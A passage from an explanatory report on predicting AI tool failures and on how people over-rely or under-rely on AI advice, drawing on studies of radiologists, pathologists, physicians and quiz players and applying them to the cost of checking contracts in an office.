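| What the assessor uses | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
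|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Full text of the question | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Summary of the wording | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The demand ratings kept most of their predictive power on new benchmarks, but the summary of the wording became useless. Its AUROC for GPT-4o was 0.40, which is worse than chance. The assessor with demand ratings also stayed well calibrated, with an average error of 0.04 on new benchmarks. It took four seconds to train for each model, compared with 300 hours for the assessor that used the full text. Zhou and colleagues scored each model separately, so differences between models can't inflate these AUROCs, but each AUROC may partly reflect how well the assessor told easy benchmarks from hard ones.

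Predictions for o1, the most capable model, worsened more, with the AUROC dropping from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues think this is partly because they had too few questions that were hard enough for strong models. Models released since are much more capable, so predicting their failures would probably require harder questions.

*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, August 2026) applied the idea to office work. The researchers estimated profiles for six Google and OpenAI models from their answers to about 19,500 rated questions. They also surveyed employees in six kinds of job and kept 410 responses. Each employee chose the five most important activities in the job, such as checking or researching. For each activity, the employee imagined a robot helper and divided 100 points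 among the five abilities it would need most. A model's suitability for an activity is the geometric mean of its abilities, weighted by these points. A geometric mean penalises weak abilities more than an ordinary average does. For example, two equally important abilities of 16 and 4 give a score of 8 instead of 10.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on all 18 activities, and the order of the models changed little between activities. Employees said most activities had similar requirements, with planning, memory and language near the top. The scores are therefore more useful for choosing a model than for deciding which work to give it. At one company, however, some activities did stand out. Communicating and researching seemed the best prospects for AI, while many current models fell short on problem solving.

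An office can't use these scores to determine whether a task is above its 48% or 89% cut-off. Employees said how important each ability was, not how much of it the work demanded, so the scores are not probabilities of success. Prunty and colleagues recommend using them to choose what to try in a pilot, but have not yet compared them with how well the models did real work. They also tested the models without the tools and outside memory that many products add. A model may also do a task differently from a person, so the abilities a programmer needs may not be the ones a model uses to write code.

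### Hard tasks and failed runs

An agent can fail because the task is too hard for it or because one particular run went wrong. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues (October 2026) show that a high AUROC may reflect only the first kind of failure. In their example, an agent attempted two software repairs ten times each and solved one nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses only these failure rates, 10% and 90%, has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs. But it gives every run of the same task the same score, so its AUROC within each task is 0.5, and it can't identify which run of the easier task will fail.

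The researchers measured the difference on real data, using large collections of repeated runs. More than 99.9% of the comparisons behind the usual AUROC were between runs that differed in task or model. In one collection of about 80,000 runs, a predictor that used only each model's failure rate on each task had an AUROC of 0.95. Repeated runs also often gave the same result. One model attempted each of 500 tasks ten times and got the same result every time on 59% of them.

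Once the failure rate in earlier runs was known, watching the current run improved predictions only a little. In a collection covering 17 models and tasks from ten fields, predictions had an AUROC of 0.89 when based on the earlier failure rate, 0.73 when based only on the steps of the current run, and 0.92 when based on both. Adding the current run to the failure rate left the Brier score at 0.103, so the predicted probabilities were no more accurate.

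Within a single task, early warnings were close to chance, with AUROCs mostly between 0.50 and 0.55. They improved as the run went on, and in one group of runs the AUROC rose from 0.51 after one step to 0.60 after ten. Failures were also easier to spot in weaker models. In the collection with 17 models, the AUROC within tasks was 0.83 for the weakest model, but 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. The models differed in more than strength, but an early-warning system tested on a weak model may not work on its stronger replacement.

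The researchers then replayed recorded runs to see which information saved more computing. With a limit of 2 million tokens, taking tasks in turn solved 53 of 500 tasks on average. Choosing tasks by their estimated chance of success per token, with estimates that started from another model's results, solved 162. Choosing with perfect knowledge of the success rates would have solved 173. These figures are somewhat generous, because the researchers took each task's average token use from the complete record, which an office wouldn't have in advance.

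In a test with a different model on 250 of the same 500 tasks, stopping runs after five steps if they seemed likely to fail led to 17 to 49 fewer solved tasks, depending on the budget, than choosing well which tasks to attempt. Doing both was no better than choosing alone. For stopping to help, the prediction of failure would have needed a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens and 0.93 with 5 million.

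A predictor whose AUROC comes from differences in task difficulty is still useful for deciding which contracts to give the tool or which answers to check, but much less useful for deciding whether to stop a run or try again. The AUROCs that Kaddour and colleagues reported for software repairs also compare different tasks, so they can't show whether a model could pick the best of several attempts at one repair.

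Most offices see each contract only once, so they have to estimate the tool's failure rate on it from similar contracts. These estimates vary widely in quality. A predictor that used the text of a software problem and the name of the project had an AUROC of only about 0.6. On the collection with 17 models, a predictor that used the task's field and a three-level difficulty rating by the people who wrote the benchmark had an AUROC of 0.83. The models failed on 31% of the tasks in the easiest level, 71% in the middle level and 96% in the hardest. An office could ask an experienced clerk to sort contracts into three levels of difficulty, then check whether the tool fails more often at the harder levels.

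### Agreement between models

If two tools give the same payment terms for a contract, how much more trustworthy that makes the answer depends on whether the tools make the same mistakes. Suppose the office buys a second tool that is also right on 40% of contracts and also takes 2 minutes to run. If the tools fail independently, both are right on 16% of contracts and both are wrong on 36%. Suppose that when both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer 10% of the time. They then agree on 19.6% of contracts, and about 82% of the shared answers are right.

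Suppose instead that the two tools tend to fail on the same contracts, so that both are right on 30% and both wrong on 50%, and that they give the same wrong answer in half of the cases where both are wrong. They then agree on 55% of contracts, much more often than independent tools do, but only 55% of the shared answers are right. If the office checks the shared answers and does the other contracts by hand, the average time per contract is 57.8 minutes with independent tools, where the second tool saves 2.2 minutes, and 59.6 minutes with similar ones, where it saves 0.4.

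In a tournament described in *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced quiz players formed teams and worked with 16 AI systems on questions written to be hard for both people and machines. On one type of question, a team gave its own answer first, then saw answers from two AIs, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and could change its answer. An AI picked at random was right 59% of the time, and at least one of the two was right on 78% of questions. So both were wrong on 22%, compared with about 16% if they had failed independently. This may be partly because many of the systems used the same few underlying models.

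An observer noted the reasons teams gave for changing an answer. When teams cited agreement between the two AIs, the new answer was right every time, compared with 92% of the time when they cited their own knowledge and 52% when they cited the confidence scores. But agreement can't always have been a safe guide, because Gor and colleagues also report that the AIs sometimes agreed on a wrong answer. When they did, teams that had been right gave up their answer more than 10% of the time.

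Agreement between a person and an AI can also mislead. When one AI gave the same wrong answer as the team and the other gave the right one, the team failed to switch to the right answer 64.5% of the time. This happened even though teams in the tournament saw the AIs' answers only after giving their own.

Models can also share errors when they predict success, as Kaddour and colleagues found with the three they tested. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between two models' success rates on the same 500 tasks. The two models tended to do badly on the same tasks, though not necessarily by making the same mistakes, so a second model is often least helpful on the tasks the first one fails.

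Because of the same correlation, another model's past results can help in choosing tasks, as they did in the replay with a budget of 2 million tokens. But in another collection, where the earlier results came from different models in a different set-up, using them reduced the number of solved tasks from 52.5 to 46.1. An office that replaces its tool can start with its old record of which contracts were hard, but it should update that record with the new tool's results as soon as it has some.

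### What users expect

People often decide where to use a tool based on their sense of what it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people form that sense. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 such examples, with questions from 79 tasks ranging from mathematics to law.

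For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, they followed patterns that a small language model could learn. Judging by what the model learned, people seem more likely to change their estimate after a wrong answer than after a right one. They also seem to treat failing an easy question as stronger evidence about a hard one than passing it.

These expectations can make a more capable model do worse in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can only do arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who sees that the first model can't do calculus gives it only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. A user who sees the second model succeed at multivariable calculus may expect it to do all three. If the user gives it 100 questions of each kind, it gets 200 right and 100 wrong.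 It answers more questions correctly than the first model, but the user is worse off with it if each mistake does more harm than a right answer does good.

To test whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues compared the performance of eight models with estimates of what people expected from them. A model scored higher when people expected it to succeed on questions it got right and fail on questions it got wrong. For a user who relies on a model when more than 50% confident that it is right, the two cases counted equally, and GPT-4 had the highest score, 0.57. For a user who needs 99% confidence, the model's mistakes counted 99 times as much, and GPT-4 came last with 0.379, while Alpaca, a much smaller model, came first with 0.392.

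That difference is small, and the comparison used only 500 pairs of questions for each model. The expectations also came from the small language model trained on the survey, not directly from people who had used GPT-4. The reversal is therefore weak evidence about any particular model, and all eight are now old. The risk still matters in offices where errors are serious, because clerks who see a few impressive answers may give a tool work it can't do.

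The quiz tournament shows how well experienced people can predict an AI's success with more practice. On some questions, the AIs could answer on their own, and a wrong answer could cost the team points. Teams could stop an AI from answering for the rest of the game, but had to decide before seeing its answer. The researchers estimate that eight of the nine teams earned more points this way than they would have by leaving their AIs on throughout, and that those eight got 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. But only 9% of the decisions came at the best moment, while 73% came too late, often after the AI had lost points, and 18% came too early. The ninth team, one of the strongest, silenced its AIs too readily.

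Teams also got better at choosing between two AIs that disagreed, and the share of these choices they got right rose from 27% to 75% over the tournament. They saw the answers and explanations before choosing, so this partly reflects skill at judging answers as well as predicting them. Each game also had its own theme, which could account for some of the change. Players found out soon after each decision whether the AIs were right, whereas a clerk may not hear about a wrong payment term for months. An office that wants clerks to learn from experience should show them which of the tool's past answers were right.

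### Choosing a signal

| Signal | Cost | Data needed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor | little per case once trained | past cases with known results | AUROC of 0.79 on new software repairs from the description alone (Ge and colleagues); weak ranking on new benchmarks (Krsteski and Meyer) |
| Capability profile | thousands of test questions per model, then a rating of each case | results on rated questions | AUROC of 0.84 on familiar tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks (Zhou and colleagues); workplace scores not yet compared with results (Prunty and colleagues) |
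| Past failure rate | several runs of each task | earlier runs of the same task | AUROC of 0.89, or 0.92 when combined with the current run (Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues) |
| Agreement between models | an extra run for every case | past results showing how often shared answers are wrong | usually a good guide in one quiz tournament, but the AIs shared errors (Gor and colleagues) |
| User's forecast | a few moments per case | experience with the tool's results | 79% of the possible gain for eight of nine quiz teams, with poor timing (Gor and colleagues) |

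AUROCs in different rows aren't directly comparable, because the tasks and models differ. For an office with repetitive work, the easiest place to start is a table of past results by kind of case, since it uses the same record the office needs to correct the tool's stated confidence. The office can then check whether, within one kind of case, such as short contracts with clean scans, the answers with higher stated confidence were right more often. If they weren't, the tool's confidence adds no information beyond the kind of case, which the clerk can see from the first page.

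## How people behave with a tool that is sometimes wrong

The cost estimates so far have mostly assumed that the clerk catches 80% of the tool's errors and never rejects a right answer. Experiments with radiologists, pathologists, military cadets and students show that people can depart far from both assumptions. In some, people followed wrong advice most of the time, and in others they lost much of the benefit of good advice.

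### How researchers measure reliance

Studies usually have people decide alone, then show them the tool's answer and let them decide again. Raees and Papangelis found this order in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. Comparing the two decisions shows how often people abandoned a right answer after wrong advice, which is over-reliance, and how often they kept a wrong answer despite right advice, which is under-reliance.

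Suppose a clerk reads 100 contracts alone and gets 80 right, then sees the answers of a tool that is right on 40. On the 60 contracts with wrong advice, the clerk was right on 50 and abandons 10 of those right answers. On the 40 with right advice, the clerk was wrong on 10 and keeps 4 of those wrong answers. The over-reliance rate is 10 out of 50, or 20%, and the under-reliance rate is 4 out of 10, or 40%. The clerk spoils 10 answers and corrects 6, so ends up with 76 right instead of 80.

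A published rate of over-reliance is hard to interpret without its denominator. The ten spoiled answers are 20% of the cases in which the clerk could make this mistake, 17% of the cases with wrong advice and 10% of all cases. Researchers have used all three denominators, and dividing by all cases makes over-reliance look rarest.

For numerical answers, researchers often measure how far a person moves towards the advice:

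weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If a pathologist first estimates that 20% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30%, they have moved halfway towards the advice, giving it a weight of 0.5. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people moved only about 30% of the way towards advice on average. Moving halfway would generally be sensible if the advice was well intentioned and independent of the person's own estimate.

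Recording a first answer takes time that the tool was supposed to save, and it may make people defend that answer. It also tends to miss errors of omission, because people usually get a second chance only when the tool gives advice. Some researchers therefore compare people's accuracy on cases with right and wrong advice, or have them read the same cases with and without the tool several weeks apart.

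The choice of participants also limits the evidence. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices, so most of what we know about experts comes from medicine.

### Why people stop checking

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) proposes that poor monitoring and automation bias both come from how people divide their attention. People with several tasks can't watch all of them closely. If the automated part seems to work, they shift their attention from checking it to the other tasks. Usually nothing bad happens, so they check even less. They may also look at evidence that the tool is wrong without taking it in.

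In the experiments that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed, over-reliance was worst when other tasks competed for attention. It affected both experts and beginners, and practice or instructions did not reliably remove it. Rosbach and colleagues note that people also over-rely on tools when they have only one task, possibly because the output is hard to verify. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), concluded that people made significantly more over-reliance errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.

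AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an eye-tracking experiment in which ten readers examined 60 breast X-ray cases without AI, and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. The AI failed to mark the cancer in 14 cases. On those cases, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The eye tracking on those cases gives some direct evidence about attention. With the AI, the readers' eyes paused less often (0.44 times per second instead of 0.47) and for slightly less time (0.54 seconds instead of 0.56).

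Those changes in eye movement were only about 5%, which seems too small to explain why readers missed so many more cancers. Readers may also have treated the lack of a mark as evidence that the breast was healthy. On the 14 healthy cases where the AI had marked something, they correctly cleared 39% with the AI and 21% without it. In this experiment, the harm came from errors of omission, and people were fairly good at dismissing false alarms. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so these figures can't show how often readers would miss cancers in ordinary screening.

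Checking less is sometimes sensible. The office is better off accepting answers above the 89% cut-off unchecked, so researchers who count every missed error as bias will include some that were not worth catching. But it is a mistake for the clerk to keep skipping checks on the negotiated contracts, where the tool is often wrong, just because it has done well on the standard ones.

### Experiments in which people followed wrong advice

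In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each one on the standard BI-RADS scale, which records how suspicious a finding is. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a rating for each mammogram, but the researchers had simulated the system. Its suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

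| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. They never rated the same mammograms without suggestions, so we can't tell how many of these mistakes they would have made anyway. The suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the ratings. The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists at every level of experience, but not how often that happens in ordinary practice.

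The first column shows that readers still gave a different rating about a fifth of the time when the suggestion was right. The inexperienced readers followed wrong suggestions and rejected right ones too often. If the percentages apply to the 40 test mammograms, these readers were right on about 62% overall, while someone who copied every suggestion would have been right on 70%.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares how nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI marks for suspected aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. On scans with false marks, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. The groups were tiny, but the pattern matches the one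 among the radiologists reading mammograms.

Rosbach and colleagues used a working AI that made its own mistakes. They asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with the AI's estimate. Half the estimates in each round had a ten-second countdown. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because some genetic tests need at least that share of tumour cells.

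In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, the participant switched to the AI's side of the 25% line. Twenty-nine of those switches corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 as an automation bias rate of 7%, but that is a share of all 560 estimates, most of which gave no opportunity for this mistake. If the AI had been on the wrong side of the line for 5 of the 20 images, for example, the participants would have made 140 estimates with wrong advice, and the 38 switches would be 27% of those. Some of the 38 may have had nothing to do with the AI, because people's estimates vary from one day to another even without advice.

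The AI still reduced the average error of the estimates, from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. A tool can therefore improve the average estimate while making more yes-or-no decisions wrong than it corrects, so an office should measure whichever result it will act on.

The AI's advice turned a right answer into a wrong one equally often with and without the countdown, 19 times each. But the average error in those cases was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without. Participants' reliance on the AI also rose with the countdown, from 0.48 to 0.54 on a measure similar to the weight of advice. More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Participants who felt more confident in their AI-assisted answers relied on it more, so a clerk's confidence in a checked answer may be a poor sign that the check was thorough.

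### Wrong advice from a chatbot

Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested advice from a language model on 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. Half received unaltered suggestions, and the others received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of the physicians chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

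Physicians given unaltered suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given some flawed suggestions scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. If the groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, their reasoning scores on the flawed cases differed by about 28 points.

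Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the trial shows the effect of wrong information, not of automation. Their objection is a good one, because both groups had suggestions from an AI and no group received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment that made such a comparison. The same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. The original trial also can't show whether the course helped, because every physician had taken it.

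This dispute makes little difference to the office's time estimate. A missed error in a contract wastes 200 minutes whether the clerk trusted the text because it came from a machine or would have trusted it from anyone. The main lesson of the trial for the office is that people can accept a language model's errors even when they know it makes them and are free to ignore it.

### Experiments in which people wasted good advice

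*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) found the opposite problem. In three experiments with about 110 people in total, participants judged whether pictures of random dots were mostly orange or mostly blue. The majority colour made up only 52% of the dots on average. On some trials, participants first saw an automated aid's judgement. They were told that the aid was right 93% of the time and that they were free to disagree with it.

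Participants were right about 84% of the time alone and 90% with the aid. They would have reached 93% by always copying the aid, so for every 100 pictures they must have overruled three more of its right answers than its wrong ones. They could have reached about 96% by perfectly weighing the aid's answers against their own judgement, which contained information that the aid lacked.

Ignorance or lack of effort probably doesn't explain this. Participants learned after every picture whether they had been right, and in the third experiment they also gained or lost points. In the first and third experiments, the aid gave a number showing how strong its evidence was, which participants could have used to decide when to overrule it. Participants improved about as much in the second experiment, which left the number out. A related study, *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, found that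 people combined their judgement with an aid's much less efficiently than pairs of people combined theirs.

Kahn and colleagues also report that participants rejected right advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then saw advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right about half the time.

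On the easier aircraft with AI advice, members of the public switched to a wrong answer in 9.0% of trials and cadets in 3.9%. Kahn and colleagues also counted rejections of right advice in 45.1% of the public's trials and 44.4% of the cadets', but these figures probably include many trials in which the person's first answer already matched the advice. Each cadet saw five easier aircraft and received AI advice on about 44% of all trials, so the cadets had about 519 easier trials with advice. Their percentages are out of 516, so they seem to cover all of those trials. If half of the advice was right, a 44.4% rejection rate would mean that cadets rejected about nine in ten right recommendations, which is hard to believe.

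The finding on wrong advice is more secure. In a separate analysis of only the trials with wrong AI advice, adjusted for differences such as age and knowledge of AI, members of the public followed the advice about 18% of the time and cadets about 8%. These rates are about twice the first ones because they leave out trials with right advice. Military training may explain the difference between the groups, but skill may too. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while members of the public identified 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The timing may also matter, since the public survey took place in 2022, three years before the cadets' survey.

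Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still being tested. The young members of the public changed theirs about as often in either case. In both groups, it made little difference whether the advice came from an AI or a person.

Physicians can also fail to benefit from good advice. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians, half of whom had access to GPT-4, worked through difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with the model and 74% for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues didn't record why the model helped so little. The physicians may have asked it poor questions, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

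### Averages over many experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the two together did worse than whichever was better alone, which was often the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). People with AI still generally did better than people without it.

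People working with an AI tended to outperform both people alone and the AI alone when the people were better at the task, but they tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. One likely reason is that people who are better at a task can also judge more accurately when the AI is wrong. Combinations of people and AI also did worse on tasks that required a decision than on tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so they are limited evidence of how people work with current models, but people probably find it harder to judge the answers of a tool that is much better than they are.

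The newer review by Sánchez, published in October 2026, found clear benefits when an AI pointed to something a doctor could inspect. In a randomized trial with 685 patients, doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients when an AI marked possible growths during colonoscopy, compared with 40.4% without the AI. Sánchez suggests that such tools help because a doctor can check a marked spot quickly, while checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. No trial has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the earlier point that a tool is worth more when checking takes little effort.

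### Which error is more common

How many wrong answers people accept, and how many right ones they reject, depends partly on how often the tool is right. A clerk who accepts half of the wrong answers and rejects a tenth of the right ones will accept 30 wrong answers and reject 4 right ones per 100 contracts if the tool is right on 40% of them. If the tool is right on 95%, the same clerk will accept 2.5 wrong answers and reject 9.5 right ones.

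At 200 minutes per missed error and 60 per contract redone needlessly, a clerk using the first tool loses 6,000 minutes per 100 contracts to missed errors and 240 to needless rework. With the second tool, the losses are 500 and 570 minutes. So the clerk needs to be more cautious with the first tool, but with the second, making the clerk less suspicious would be as useful as making them more cautious. The signal-detection experiments resemble the second case, because the aid was wrong on only 7 pictures in 100.

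But arithmetic can't explain everything, because people also behaved differently when the advice was wrong. Skill at the task is the most consistent influence on this behavior. The most experienced readers resisted wrong advice better in the mammography and aneurysm experiments, and experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. Relying less on the AI helps when its advice is wrong but does harm otherwise.

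*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions in a labelling task. Participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct the errors they flagged. An office could create the same incentive by making the clerk who reports an error redo the whole contract. Participants who were sceptical of AI also found errors more reliably than those who favoured it.

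People's experience with a tool may also push them towards one error or the other. Dratsch and colleagues started with ten correct suggestions in a row, which gave the radiologists good reason to relax. Bartlett and McCarley's participants saw all the aid's mistakes, which may have made those mistakes seem more important than they were. The two experiments differed in many other ways, so this explanation is only plausible. Clerks rarely see a tool's mistakes so promptly, so their situation is more like the radiologists'.

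### The catch rate in a cost estimate

The table shows the results for the contract tool if the clerk catches 46% of errors, like the very experienced radiologists, or 20%, like the inexperienced ones. As before, the tool is right on 40% of contracts overall, a check takes 12 minutes and a missed error loses 200. The last two columns give the cut-offs for the probability that the tool is right on a particular contract.

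| Catch rate | Average cost if the clerk checks everything (minutes) | By hand if the probability is below | Unchecked if it is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 66.8 | 48% | 89% |
| 46% | 95.4 | 66% | 81% |
| 20% | 117.2 | 71% | 71% |

As the catch rate falls, the range in which a check is worthwhile shrinks from both ends, and below about 30% it disappears. The office should then do the doubtful contracts by hand and accept the promising ones unchecked, because a 12-minute check that finds so few errors is never the cheapest choice. Some offices add a human check to every answer as a precaution, but a check this weak takes staff time and gives little protection.

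A low catch rate also reduces the value of knowing which cases are promising. Compared with working by hand, using the tool only on short contracts saves 9.8 minutes per contract when the catch rate is 80%, 2.7 minutes when it is 46%, and nothing when it is 20%.

Dratsch and colleagues measured how often radiologists gave the correct rating, which required them to notice the error and also choose the right category. A clerk who only has to notice that a quoted payment term is missing from the contract has an easier job, so the radiologists' figures are not estimates of how well a clerk checks contracts. They do show that the office has to justify its assumption that the clerk catches 80% of errors. If the office has no measurement of its own, it should check whether the tool is still worth using at 50%.

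The catch rate may also fall when the tool improves. Suppose a new version is right on 90% of short contracts instead of 70%, and the clerk, who now rarely finds an error, catches 40% of them instead of 80%. The tool makes a third as many errors, but six per 100 contracts still get through, as before. The average time per contract falls from 40.4 minutes to 28.4 because the clerk redoes fewer of them. An office would therefore be right to adopt the new version to save time, but not to reduce errors in its finished work.

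Needless rejections can also take more time than the earlier estimate allowed. If a clerk using the original tool on short contracts rejected a fifth of its right answers, about as often as the radiologists departed from right suggestions, this would add 0.7 × 0.2 × 60 = 8.4 minutes per contract. That is more than two-fifths of the 19.6 minutes the tool saves when the clerk catches 80% of errors.

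## Arranging the work so that people rely on the right cases

An office that has found a useful signal, such as contract length, can apply it as a rule and give the tool only short contracts. The clerk still has to decide which of the tool's answers to accept. The office can influence these decisions through what it shows the clerk and when, but the results vary. In their review of 22 studies, Raees and Papangelis found that such measures helped people rely on the right answers in seven studies, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six.

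People who become more suspicious of the tool often catch more wrong answers but also reject more right ones. On the short contracts, where the tool is right 70% of the time, catching one percentage point more of the wrong answers saves 0.3 × 0.01 × (200 − 60) = 0.42 minutes per contract. Rejecting one percentage point more of the right answers loses 0.7 × 0.01 × 60 = 0.42 minutes, so the two cancel out. Making people more suspicious is therefore worth trying only when errors are more frequent or waste more time than they do here.

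### Showing reliability case by case

A clerk who knows only that the tool is right on 70% of short contracts has no reason to check one answer harder than another. A signal next to each answer can direct the clerk's effort to the doubtful ones. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such a signal on 72 physicians who had taken training in AI. Each physician assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained serious errors that the researchers planted. A control group saw only the recommendations. The other physicians, who also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks and a traffic-light signal for each case, scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

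According to the trial's registration, listed on ClinicalTrials.Veeva under the same title, the traffic light's color depended on the average confidence that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 reported in the recommendation. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange in between.

The researchers tested the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so we can't attribute the gain to either one alone. If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, scores on those cases rose by about 15 points. The light may work less well outside the trial, because other models can probably detect a planted error fairly easily but often make the same natural errors as the tool. There, GPT-5.1 would also be checking its own mistakes.

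An earlier experiment with pilots gives better evidence for showing confidence case by case. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an automated aid to help them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half also saw a confidence level that changed with conditions. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. With only 15 pilots in each group, the size of the benefit is uncertain.

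The form of the advice also affects how much harm errors do. In *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, 27 pilots handled simulated icing with no aid, with a display of the aircraft's condition, or with a display that told them what to do. Both displays helped when they were accurate, but when they were inaccurate, pilots did worse than those without an aid, especially if the display gave commands. A contract tool that shows the clerk the clause it found may therefore be safer than one that shows only "approve".

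### When the displayed confidence is wrong

People can be more likely to accept an AI's wrong answer when it is shown with high confidence. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs. Participants chose one of three cities, saw an AI's suggestion with a percentage confidence, and could then change their answer. The AI's average confidence differed between groups, but it was right 70% of the time in all of them.

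| Average stated confidence | How often people adopted the AI's suggestions | Gain in accuracy from the AI (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 6.5 |
| 70% | 57% | 11.9 |
| 80% | 70% | 7.2 |

People followed wrong suggestions 41% of the time when the AI was overconfident, compared with 28% when its confidence was accurate. Only 26% of the people using the overconfident AI noticed that it was overconfident. Its confidence was 10 points too high on average, while the programming models that Kaddour and colleagues tested were overconfident in their finished repairs by more than 30 points. An office should therefore use past results to correct a tool's confidence figures before showing them to anyone.

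A tool's confidence scores can be accurate on average and still be high for some wrong answers. Suppose a clerk catches 80% of the tool's errors when its answers are unmarked. The office then adds a display that marks high-confidence answers green and low-confidence answers red. With the same total checking time, the clerk now catches 90% of the errors marked red but only 40% of those marked green, because the clerk checks green answers less carefully. The clerk will catch fewer errors than before if more than a fifth of them are marked green. Before introducing the display, an office can use its past results to count how many errors would have been marked green.

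Showing people the AI's confidence may also just make them more cautious. In one experiment in *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), people who saw the AI's confidence relied less on its wrong answers but also less on its right ones, and they did no better overall. The signal may be weakest when people disagree with the AI, which is when they need it most. In the quiz tournament, Gor and colleagues found that in these cases the AI's stated confidence was little better than chance at showing whether the team or the AI was right. An office should test its signal separately on the cases where the clerk and the tool disagree.

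### Deciding before seeing the advice

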